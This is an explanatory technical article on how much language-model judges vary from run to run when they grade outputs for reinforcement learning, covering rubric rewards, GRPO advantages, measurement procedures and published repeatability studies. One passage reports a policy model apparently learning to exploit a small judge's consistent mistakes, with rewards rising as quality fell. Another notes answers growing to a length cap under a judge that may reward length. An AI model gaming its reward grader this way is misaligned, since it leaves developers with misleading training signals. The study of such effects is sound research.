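# Run-to-run variance of language-model judges used as reward graders

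## How a model judge turns an output into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling its outputs, scoring each one, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the reward, and whatever computes it is the reward grader. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be ordinary software that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Software cannot check a medical explanation or an essay this way, so developers prompt a second language model, the judge, to score it. The judge can give the same output different scores on different runs, even under nominally identical settings. The spread of those scores is the judge's run-to-run variance, and it enters the training signal because training maximises the score.

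*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a form of this grading that later work has widely copied. Each training prompt had its own rubric, a list of 7 to 20 weighted requirements that another language model wrote from a reference answer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then graded the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter model in training. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, the best variant of this method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on only a 1–10 score from a judge.

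By 2026 rubric rewards are common in research. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list nineteen methods for text, agents, images and audio. Nine of them train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method described below, or an extension of it. *Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics automatically and tests them by training a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, call rubric rewards "increasingly used" in post-training but give no figure. Research papers are also a poor guide to how much commercial training relies on rubric rewards.

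### From prompt to verdict

Gunjal and colleagues' medical data includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria, including applying the correct formula (weight 5), recommending about 150 mEq (weight 5), and explaining why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit (weight 4). The model in training writes an answer. The grader then pastes the question, the answer and one or more criteria into a fixed template and sends the result to the judge.

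The judge writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token from them. The temperature setting spreads or sharpens these probabilities, which changes how often the software draws a token other than the most probable one.

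If a judge returns its verdict immediately and gives "pass" a probability of 0.7, seven calls in ten will pass the output on average. Many judges write some reasoning first, which introduces randomness before the verdict. One reply may start by noting that the answer's formula is correct, another by noting that a warning is missing. Every later token depends on the text so far, so by the time the judge gives its verdict, "pass" may be almost certain in one reply and almost impossible in the other. The pass probability that matters for the reward is the average over all the reasoning the judge could have written. The verdict token's probability in a single reply can be close to 0 or 1 even when the verdict varies from call to call.

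Liu and colleagues had judges return only a rating from 1 to 5, with no rationale, and read the probabilities of the five digits directly. If a judge gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 3 a probability of 0.4, its expected rating is 3.6. An ordinary grader, which samples a single digit, would return 4 on some calls and 3 on others.

Once the judge's reply is complete, code extracts the verdict. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, constrain the judge to a fixed JSON format and retry failed calls, and each retry samples a new reply. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The operator then chooses whether that criterion is left out of the score, counts as zero or earns partial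 credit.

### The three main verdict formats

A judge can grade each criterion separately as pass or fail. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call such criteria atomic because the evaluator decides only whether something is present, not how much of it there is. Ahmadi and colleagues make one call per criterion, and those calls took up most of their 26-hour training runs. Putting all the criteria into one call uses less compute, but the judge then generates all the verdicts in the same response.

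A judge can read the whole rubric and return one overall rating, which code rescales to the range 0 to 1. If a 1–10 scale is stretched to fill that range, a one-point change in the rating moves the reward by one ninth. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results with overall ratings. But Ahmadi and colleagues, using a different judge and training a different model, found that overall ratings raised accuracy by 13.8% relative to the untrained model, while their own reward, built from per-criterion verdicts, raised it by 38.7%. They attribute the difference partly to variance introduced by holistic judgement. That may be right, but their experiment cannot confirm it because they compared trained models, not repeated verdicts.

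In a **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two outputs and names the better one. Liu and colleagues' prompt forces a choice even when the outputs are similar, so the judge's choice between near-equal outputs may be close to random. The trainer must then convert wins into a number for each output, such as the share of comparisons it won. Whether comparisons or ratings work better can vary with the judge, and the difference can be large. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge, the model trained on comparisons scored 0.172 on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, against 0.310 for the model trained on ratings. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the comparison-trained model scored slightly higher, 0.312 to 0.296.

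### From verdicts to a training update

For pass-or-fail verdicts, Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as a weighted share of the criteria passed:

reward = (sum of w × v) / (sum of w)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and v is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. They phrase pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so every weight in this sum is positive. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights for unwanted behaviour, divide by the sum of the positive weights, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1.

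GRPO does not use this reward as it stands. For each prompt the trainer samples a group of outputs, called rollouts: 16 in Gunjal and colleagues' runs, 8 in Liu and colleagues', 6 in Ahmadi and colleagues'. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a judge scores every rollout for a prompt 0.1 too high, the group mean rises by the same amount and the error cancels out. If all rollouts get the same reward, the prompt provides no training signal, as Ahmadi and colleagues point out. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward, whether they reflect quality or chance.

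### Four things that people call noise

People who run graders use "noise" for at least four problems. A repeated identical call can reveal only one of them.

| Kind | How to expose it | Visible in identical repeats? |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variance | Send the same prompt and output to the same judge again | Yes |
| Bias | Average many calls and compare with a trusted reference | No |
| Sensitivity to wording | Rephrase or reorder the prompt, keeping judge and output fixed | No |
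| Disagreement between judges | Change the judge, keeping prompt and output fixed | No |

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging unlimited calls. On Rao and Callison-Burch's set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash scored on average 0.17 above the reference labels. Such leniency would largely cancel within a GRPO group if it applied equally to every output, unlike a preference for some outputs over others. Liu and colleagues found that the share of a model's answers reaching a 4,000-character cap rose from about 4% to 97% after training against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A judge that rewards length would produce this pattern, even if it gave each answer exactly the same score on every repeat.

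Sensitivity to wording is easy to confuse with both variance and bias. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's phrasing, its formatting and the required output schema can all shift scores. If the grader uses one fixed template, any such shift affects every call and acts as a bias. If the grader shuffles the answer options on each call, the same sensitivity makes scores vary between calls, though those calls no longer have identical inputs.

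Different judges can disagree even when each one's ratings are stable. Liu and colleagues describe an answer to an ethics question about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override the refusal, but the answer argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini's expected rating was 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's was 1.96. Each expected rating is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each digit, so random sampling cannot explain the gap. Out of 25,600 rollouts, a filter excluded those on which the two judges disagreed strongly, and GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating on 99.61% of the excluded rollouts.

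Simple agreement figures mix differences between judges with run-to-run variance. Rao and Callison-Burch report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of verdicts about the criteria for research reports. Some of the remaining 21.5% may be run-to-run variance, since two calls to a single judge will disagree 42% of the time on a criterion that it passes with probability 0.7 (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Measuring how much comes from real differences between the models would require repeated calls to each judge.

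### A five-criterion example

Suppose a rubric has five criteria with weights 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 10. For one output, the judge always passes the other four criteria but passes the weight-3 criterion with probability 0.7. The reward is therefore 1.0 on an average of seven calls in ten and 0.7 on the other three. The mean reward is 0.91, although no single call returns that value. The standard deviation is 0.3 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.14.

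For any rubric of pass-or-fail criteria in which criterion i has weight wᵢ and pass probability pᵢ, the run-to-run variance of the reward is

variance = (sum of wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (sum of wᵢ)²

The term p(1 − p) is zero for a criterion that always passes or always fails and peaks at p = 0.5, so most of the variance comes from borderline criteria. Weights are squared, so an uncertain criterion with weight 3 contributes nine times as much variance as an equally uncertain one with weight 1. In theory, splitting a judgement into parts reduces the variance. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a single pass-or-fail verdict at p = 0.5 and about 0.22 for the average of five such verdicts with equal weights.

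All of this requires the verdicts to be independent from call to call. That is a reasonable assumption when each criterion has its own call, because each verdict is then a separate draw. The output is fixed here, so the tendency of good outputs to pass many criteria together, which is a correlation across outputs, does not matter. When one call returns all the verdicts, a harsh opening sentence from the judge can lower several of them at once. The numerator of the formula then needs a covariance term, 2wᵢwⱼ Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ), for every pair of criteria.

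The difference can be large. Suppose one of the weight-2 criteria in the example also passes with probability 0.7. The standard deviation is about 0.17 if the verdicts are independent and about 0.23 if the two criteria always pass or fail together.

The formula also assumes that the reward is a plain weighted average, but some graders add a bonus for perfection. One of Ahmadi and colleagues' rewards gives up to 15 points in proportion to the weighted share passed, plus 5 more if the output satisfies every positive criterion and triggers no negative one. The original example would then score either 20 points or 10.5, so the same uncertain verdict moves the reward by almost half of its maximum instead of three tenths. Dropping criteria that the judge cannot assess can also add variance. If the judge fails the weight-3 criterion, the plain reward is 0.7, but if it answers "cannot assess" and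 the grader drops the criterion, the reward is 7/7, or 1.0. A judge that switches between these two verdicts would make the reward vary even if it never passed the criterion.

GRPO then turns these differences into updates. In a group of four rollouts that are all exactly as good as the output in the example, each has an expected reward of 0.91, but about three times in four the judge will give some of them 1.0 and others 0.7. If three rollouts receive 1.0 and one receives 0.7, the advantages are about +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the one, and training pushes the model away from an answer that was no worse than the others. Lowering the uncertain criterion's weight from 3 to 1 would not help in this group, because the rewards would be closer together but dividing by their standard deviation would produce the same advantages. In a real group the rollouts also differ in quality, and a smaller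 weight does help there, because the uncertain criterion then affects the rewards less relative to differences on the other criteria.

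## Measuring a judge's variance and relating it to training

The five-criterion example took the judge's pass probabilities as known, but an operator has to estimate them by sending the same outputs to the same judge many times, under the conditions that training will use. Published checks differ widely in size. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, graded 200 instances per task ten times each, while *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) graded ten model outputs ten times each. If one output in ten is borderline, a random sample of ten will contain none about a third of the time, so a check that small can easily miss the outputs on which the judge is least stable.

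### A measurement procedure

1. Freeze a set of real rollouts. Save whole groups, since GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt, and take them from early, middle and late in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, built their test set from responses that they saved during GRPO runs.
2. Add borderline outputs as a separate set. Grade a large pool two or three times, keep the outputs whose verdicts split, and discard those first verdicts before measuring. Some outputs will have split by luck, and counting the split that selected them would exaggerate the noise.
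3. Fix the prompt, rubric, output format, model version, temperature and reply-length limit at the values that training will use. A measurement at temperature 0 does not apply to a grader that samples at temperature 1.
4. Grade each output about ten times.
5. Spread the calls over hours and server loads. Two calls on each of five days, at different times of day, cover more conditions than ten calls in one minute.
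6. Switch off every cache that could return a stored verdict. A stored verdict always matches the original, so a cache can make an unstable judge look perfectly repeatable.
7. For every call, log the time, the exact prompt, all sampling settings, the model version that the provider reports, the raw reply and the extracted verdict.
8. Count parsing failures separately. If the grader retries a failed call, keep the failed reply and record the retry.

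Grading fifty groups of eight rollouts, with ten judge calls per rollout, takes 4,000 calls. That is half the number needed for one training pass over 1,000 prompts with the same group size and one call per rollout.

Parsing failures can greatly change a judge's measured error rate. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check 210 constructed short answers against ten-item checklists. Thirty replies could not be parsed into ten verdicts, and two of the fifteen questions lost all fourteen of their answers. In the replies that did parse, 4.72% of verdicts were wrong. Counting every missing verdict as an error raises that to 18.3%. In training, the effect of a missing verdict depends on the grader's code, which may assign zero reward or retry, so any account of how the reward varies should include missing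 verdicts.

Ten calls give only a rough estimate of a single output's pass probability, with a standard error of 0.16 when the true probability is 0.5. Averages over hundreds of outputs are much more precise, but less precise than they would be if the outputs were independent, because rollouts for the same prompt share a rubric and tend to share its ambiguities. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling whole prompts, as Zhu does with questions.

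### The statistics

| Statistic | How to compute it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of an output's verdicts that differ from its most common verdict | Finding unstable outputs and criteria |
| Disagreement between two calls | Share of all pairs of calls on an output that disagree | Predicting how often a regrade changes a verdict |
| Within-output standard deviation | Spread of the reward over repeated calls on one output | Expressing noise in units of reward |
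| Intraclass correlation | Variance between outputs divided by total variance | Judging how well a single score separates the outputs in a given set |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | Comparing two complete grading runs |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) | Comparing any number of runs, with gaps or ordered scores |

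A judge that passes an output with probability 0.8 has a flip rate of 0.2, and two of its calls will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Zhang and colleagues report the probability that two calls agree, which would be 0.68 here. They make five calls for each response and criterion and calculate the fraction of the ten possible pairs that agree, so a four-to-one split scores 0.6.

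The flip rate comes out too low on borderline outputs when there are few calls, because chance determines which verdict is most common. For an output with a pass probability of 0.5, the measured flip rate averages 0.38 over ten calls and 0.31 over five, instead of 0.5. The disagreement rate between pairs of calls does not have this bias. An average flip rate can't be converted into an average disagreement rate without data on the individual outputs. An average flip rate of 0.1 could mean that every output flips a tenth of the time, which gives a disagreement rate of 0.18, or that a fifth of outputs flip half the time and the rest never flip, which gives 0.10. The distinction matters because in the second case rewriting a few criteria might remove most of the noise.

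The within-output standard deviation is the most useful of the six measures for a reward grader because it is in the same units as the reward and doesn't depend on how far apart the outputs' average scores are. The combined figure for several outputs is the square root of their average variance.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each and found an ICC of 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini. It used ICC(2,1), which describes the reliability of a single call and counts a shift affecting every output in a run as error. Other versions ignore such shifts, so a report should name the version it uses.

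Kappa and alpha correct for the agreement two runs would reach by chance. If two runs agree on 90% of verdicts and half of all verdicts are passes, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If 90% of verdicts are passes, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44, although the same share of verdicts changed. Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 like one between 1 and 5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, recommends weighted kappa for ordered ratings and notes that kappa with quadratic weights estimates the ICC. Alpha suits the protocol above better than kappa because it handles all ten runs at once and allows missing verdicts.

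### Splitting the variance into outputs, repeats and days

Analysis of variance can divide the total spread of scores by source. Each score is modelled as a sum:

score = overall mean + output effect + day effect + output-by-day effect + repeat error

The output effect is the judge's long-run average score for an output, relative to the average across outputs. The day effect moves all scores up or down together, as might happen if a provider changed the model. The output-by-day effect covers daily shifts that affect some outputs and not others. Repeat error is the variation between calls on the same output on the same day.

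With n outputs, d days and r calls per output per day, the operator computes four mean squares (MS), which are variances multiplied by the number of scores in each average. MS(repeat) is the average variance among calls on the same output and day. MS(output) is d × r times the variance of the output averages, and MS(day) is n × r times the variance of the day averages. For MS(output × day), the operator takes the average score for each output on each day, subtracts the overall mean and the output and day effects, sums the squares of the remainders, divides by (n − 1)(d − 1), and multiplies by r.

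Here are invented values for 400 outputs, five days and two calls a day, with mean squares of 0.0084 for repeats, 0.0116 for output × day, 0.3316 for days and 0.1116 for outputs:

| Source | Estimate of its variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | MS(repeat) | 0.0084 |
| Output by day | (MS(output × day) − MS(repeat)) / r | 0.0016 |
| Days | (MS(day) − MS(output × day)) / (n × r) | 0.0004 |
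| Outputs | (MS(output) − MS(output × day)) / (d × r) | 0.0100 |

If the grader scores a whole group on the same day, the day effect cancels because it is the same for every rollout, but the output-by-day effect does not. The noise variance that matters for training is therefore 0.0016 + 0.0084 = 0.0100, a standard deviation of 0.1. An operator who made all ten calls on one day would have measured only the 0.0084, because each output's average would have included any effect of that day.

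The design needs both repeated calls within each day and more than one day. With one call per output per day, the output-by-day effect cannot be separated from repeat error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which models benchmark scores in a similar way, uses three runs for this reason and notes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". Five days may be enough to reveal a large day effect but will not measure a small one well. A simulation by Zhu had the same problem with three wordings of a judge's prompt. The true variance between wordings was 0.175, and the estimates from individual simulated studies had a standard deviation of 0.183.

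### Why a good reliability figure can mislead

Reliability is a ratio, and the judge controls only part of it:

reliability = variance in true quality / (variance in true quality + judge variance)

A judge with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.1 has a reliability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9 on a mixed set of outputs whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.3. Inside a GRPO group whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same judge's reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, even though it is equally noisy. Psychometricians call this effect range restriction. It matters a great deal here because validation sets usually mix many prompts and models of different strengths, while a group holds several attempts by one model at one prompt.

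*The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes 55.3% of the variance in its scores to differences between questions and 44.7% to the judge's randomness. GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same question, so the 55.3% could be useless as a training signal.

Zhu's paper makes the general argument with a different coefficient, Kuder–Richardson 20 (KR-20), which measures how consistently the items on a pass-or-fail checklist rank the responses. KR-20 is easy to compute because it needs only one grading run and no correct labels, but a low value doesn't show that the judge is unreliable. Zhu built the 210 answers so that the correct verdict on every item was known. For the 180 answers that parsed, KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones, so a grader that never errs would have scored about the same as the judge.

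The near match is partly luck, because independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered within responses and questions, which raised it again. The simulations are stronger evidence. With the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only how much the responses differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 10% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.451 on one simulated set, and a judge with a 20% error rate had 0.457 on a more varied set.

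KR-20 does not measure the reliability of repeated calls, and Zhu graded each response only once, so the paper does not measure run-to-run variance. But range restriction affects any ratio that includes the variance between outputs, such as the ICC. Zhu applies the point to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), in which Choi, Park and colleagues estimate each output's quality from ratings under several versions of a prompt. They divide the variance in estimated quality by that variance plus estimation uncertainty, accept values above 0.7, and read low values as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". A good judge could fall below 0.7 on a set of similar outputs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, rightly warns that all its ratios depend on the choice of essays, which the researchers selected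 to cover the range of human scores.

The paper recommends reporting the make-up of the test set with every reliability figure, and computing the same coefficient on correct labels where they exist. It also recommends reporting the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates for each checklist item. These rates were the informative ones for Claude Haiku 4.5, which passed 10.4% of the items that an answer lacked and failed 0.1% of those it contained. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. For a reward grader, the within-output standard deviation and the spread of quality inside real training groups are also worth reporting.

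Zhu also objects to using repeated calls to test a judge, since at a fixed prompt they capture only sampling noise. In a pilot with 20 responses, two runs gave identical scores and therefore a reliability of 1.000, but a very inaccurate judge that gave the same scores on every run would also have a reliability of 1.000. Zhu is right that repeatability doesn't show that a judge is good, but operators still need repeated calls to measure how much randomness reaches the reward.

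### Judge noise inside a GRPO group

Reliability in training depends on how much quality varies among the outputs in a group. The variance of the output averages within a group overstates this, because each average still contains some judge noise. Subtracting the within-output variance divided by the number of calls per output corrects for that noise. For example, if the output averages in a typical group have a variance of 0.011 and ten calls on one output have a variance of 0.010, the variance in quality is 0.011 − 0.010/10 = 0.010, and a single call has a reliability of 0.010/(0.010 + 0.010) = 0.5. One group of eight outputs is too small for a stable estimate, but pooling the variances over all groups from the same stage of training gives a more stable one. Reliability may fall later in training even if the judge stays the same, because the outputs may become more alike.

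Let a rollout's "true quality" be the judge's own average score over unlimited calls. The correlation between a single score and true quality is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.71 when the reliability is 0.5. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, scoring each rollout once at that reliability ranks a random pair correctly 75% of the time, compared with 90% at a reliability of 0.9. A biased judge's scores would correlate less well with what the operator wants.

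GRPO needs the sign of each advantage to be right. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the gap between a rollout's score and the group mean as the true gap plus the rollout's own judge error, minus the group's average judge error. At a reliability of 0.5, a rollout one standard deviation better than the group average gets a negative advantage about one time in six in a large group, and training pushes the model away from it. Rollouts closer to the average get the wrong sign more often.

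In the extreme case of the earlier example, where four rollouts are equally good, every difference in reward is noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales that noise to the same size whatever the judge's variance, so a judge with a tenth of the variance would do no better in such a group unless its scores tied exactly. These errors are random and don't push the model consistently in any direction, but they make the updates less accurate because the group's advantages are as large as those of a group with real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO-style normalisation. For a given amount of noise, the minimum error in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of rewards for that prompt.

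Trainers can leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tried this with a learned reward model that gave noisy, closely spaced scores. The resulting model won more comparisons on two chat benchmarks and wrote more varied text. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. The experiment did not use a prompted judge, but the arithmetic is the same.

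Coarse scores offer some protection against judge noise, because equally good rollouts often get identical rewards and so produce no update, but they also hide real differences. Zhang and colleagues compared pass-or-fail verdicts with 0–10 ratings on each criterion. Ratings produced fewer ties within groups in all eight settings, and the models trained on them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. Many of those margins were smaller than the spread between training runs, so this is weak evidence that the extra detail helped.

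A judge with little run-to-run variance can still be a poor reward grader. In the same study, judges that returned a verdict with no explanation were the most repeatable, but they produced the best-trained model in only 3 of 16 settings, compared with 12 for judges that gave a verdict and then explained it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly constant rewards within each of the eight training groups examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge varied its rewards more within groups and trained the better model.

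### Training experiments with added noise

The direct experiment would add zero-mean noise of known size to a judge's scores and train otherwise identical models on the results. The closest published work corrupts test results or answer checks instead. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used GRPO to train models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and flipped test results at random. They redrew the flips each time a problem came up, so the noise behaved like run-to-run variance rather than a fixed bias. They scored the trained models on 90 other problems with the true test results.

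The table gives the best score each model reached at a flip probability of 10%. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Each test result on its own | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for every rollout in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
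| All tests, for every rollout in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |

Independent errors lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, roughly a tenth of the gain from training. Errors shared by the whole group lowered them by at most 1.4 points. In the paper's headline result, which is for shared errors, Qwen3 8B's average scores late in training stayed within one point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20%. Shared errors are mild because flipping every result in a group reverses all its advantages, so the average advantage at flip rate p is (1 − 2p) times the clean one and keeps the same sign at these flip rates. Independent errors, by contrast, can reorder the rollouts within a group.

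A judge that grades each rollout in a separate call makes independent errors, so the second and third rows of the table are the relevant ones, and the reassuring 20% figure does not apply. Flipping each of three tests with probability 0.1 gives the reward a standard deviation of about 0.17, close to the 0.14 of the five-criterion example, so the size of the noise is realistic. But random flips hit clear successes and failures as often as borderline outputs, whereas a real judge's noise is concentrated on the borderline ones. Random flips therefore probably do more damage at the same flip rate. They also pull every expected reward towards 0.5, which zero-mean noise would not do. Plesner and colleagues ran the independent-error conditions only twice for Qwen3 8B and once for GLM4 9B.

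They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising. That loss is far bigger than any in the table. Rising rewards with falling quality suggest that the model was learning to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes. The evidence is tentative because there was only one run per judge.

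Theoretical papers disagree about whether noise merely slows learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on the share of correct outputs that the grader passes minus the share of incorrect outputs that it passes. If this difference is positive, learning still goes in the right direction. When verdicts on correct and incorrect outputs are equally likely to be flipped, the difference stays positive at any flip rate below 50%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead proves, under its own assumptions, that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse final model. With a fixed training budget, slower learning also leaves a worse model, so an operator may not be able to tell which effect occurred.

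Corrections for noisy rewards exist, but they need more information than repeated calls to the judge provide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the verifier passed 10% of wrong mathematics answers and failed 20% of correct ones during training. Two corrections based on those error rates brought average results on six benchmarks close to those of training without the errors. Estimating such rates for a real judge requires a set of answers that are correctly labeled as right or wrong.

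A method that reduces the effect of random noise can increase the effect of bias. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) corrupted rubric verdicts and measured how far the resulting advantages moved from the clean ones, both for an ordinary rubric score and for a reward that uses a statistical model of how well each criterion separates outputs. When verdicts on 30% of the criteria were randomly flipped at a rate of 0.20, the statistical reward stayed closer to the clean advantages than the ordinary score did in all 19 test conditions. When the corruption instead made the judge more lenient according to response length, the statistical reward was further from the clean advantages in all 19.

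## What repeated-grading studies have found

Across six studies, published estimates of how often a judge contradicts itself range from under 1% of verdicts to more than a quarter. Verdicts varied a lot when judges chose between whole answers, but almost never changed when they checked single criteria. In a further study, models asked to rank nearly tied candidates often gave a different ranking when the same request was repeated.

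### Choosing between whole answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, two small OpenAI models, as judges at temperature 1. Its 29 questions covered ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics. Each question came with one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o, and the author chose pairs in which both answers were good. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, replying "A", "B" or "tie", and also rated every answer from 1 to 10.

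The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, or 13.6% overall. Most questions were much steadier, with median flip rates of 4% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4o mini never changed its verdict on eight questions, and GPT-4.1 mini never changed its verdict on ten. The least stable question had a flip rate of 56%, which the paper calls worse than a coin flip, but the flip rate can reach two thirds when there are three possible verdicts.

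The study randomised which answer came first in each of the 50 trials, so its flip rate mixes the judge's sampling variance with any effect of order. Suppose a judge prefers one answer with probability 0.9 when that answer comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. With the order fixed, the flip rate is 10% in one order and 30% in the other, an average of 20%. With the order randomised, the judge picks that answer 60% of the time, and the flip rate is 40%. The published tables don't separate the two orders, so readers can't tell from them how much of the 13.6% is run-to-run variance.

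The paper also uses "Response A" for two different things, the answer that the judge saw first and the answer that GPT-4o mini wrote. GPT-4o mini as judge favoured A on 21 of the 29 questions, and the paper attributes this to a bias towards the first position. If A means GPT-4o mini's answer, the result could instead be a preference for its own writing, as the paper acknowledges. If A means the first position, the flip rates are hard to interpret, because a judge that always preferred the same answer would alternate between "A" and "B" and appear to flip half the time.

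Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found even more variance with identical prompts on every run. Three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 32B, each graded everything three times at temperature 0.6. On 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions for chatbots, the judges named the better conversation or declared a tie. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.265 for Llama, 0.507 for the DeepSeek distillation and 0.563 for Qwen3. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs. Comparisons can therefore be very noisy even without random ordering.

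*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge on Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, without changing anything, and 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed. The overall benchmark score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points between reruns because most of these changes cancelled out. The evidence is narrow. It covers one judge family on one day, comparing two models that the researchers chose because their published result was close to 50%.

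Averages in other studies were similarly steady. In the repeated gradings for *MÖVE*, which used GPT-4o mini as judge, the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. GRPO, however, uses the reward of each individual rollout, where run-to-run variation has not been averaged out. A team that uses the same judge for benchmarks and training could therefore easily overestimate the stability of its training rewards from its benchmark scores.

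### Checking single criteria

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a language model explore a code repository and write a rubric for fixing a particular bug. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, then checked proposed fixes against the rubric without running any code. The criteria could be very concrete, such as whether the fix modified a particular class in a particular file.

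To test repeatability, the researchers had GPT-5 grade 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3 32B, five times each. Each set included five criteria from each of 20 tasks. They counted a criterion as flaky if any of its five verdicts differed. By that strict standard, 2% of Sonnet's criteria and 9% of Qwen3's were flaky.

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check for a benchmark of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about codebases five times each. Its verdicts were unanimous on 506 of 510 criteria (99.2%), and average kappa between runs was 0.983. Three experts had already checked every task, and the team had removed any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous, so verdicts may be less consistent with an unreviewed rubric written by a language model.

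An answer to one of these codebase questions passes only if it meets every criterion, so a single changed verdict can change the result for the whole answer. If the four unstable criteria belonged to four different answers that met all their other criteria, four of the 30 results (13%) would have depended on the run.

The third check is the most relevant to training because it tested a judge that researchers used as a reward grader. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, decided whether a mathematical solution met each rubric criterion and which step the criterion referred to. A typical criterion is that the solution multiplies two given equations to obtain a stated product. Over ten gradings of ten solutions, the agreement rate was 0.983 for the verdicts and 0.997 for the step numbers. These estimates are rough because ten solutions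 would have only about 66 criteria in total, based on the average rubric length in the wider sample.

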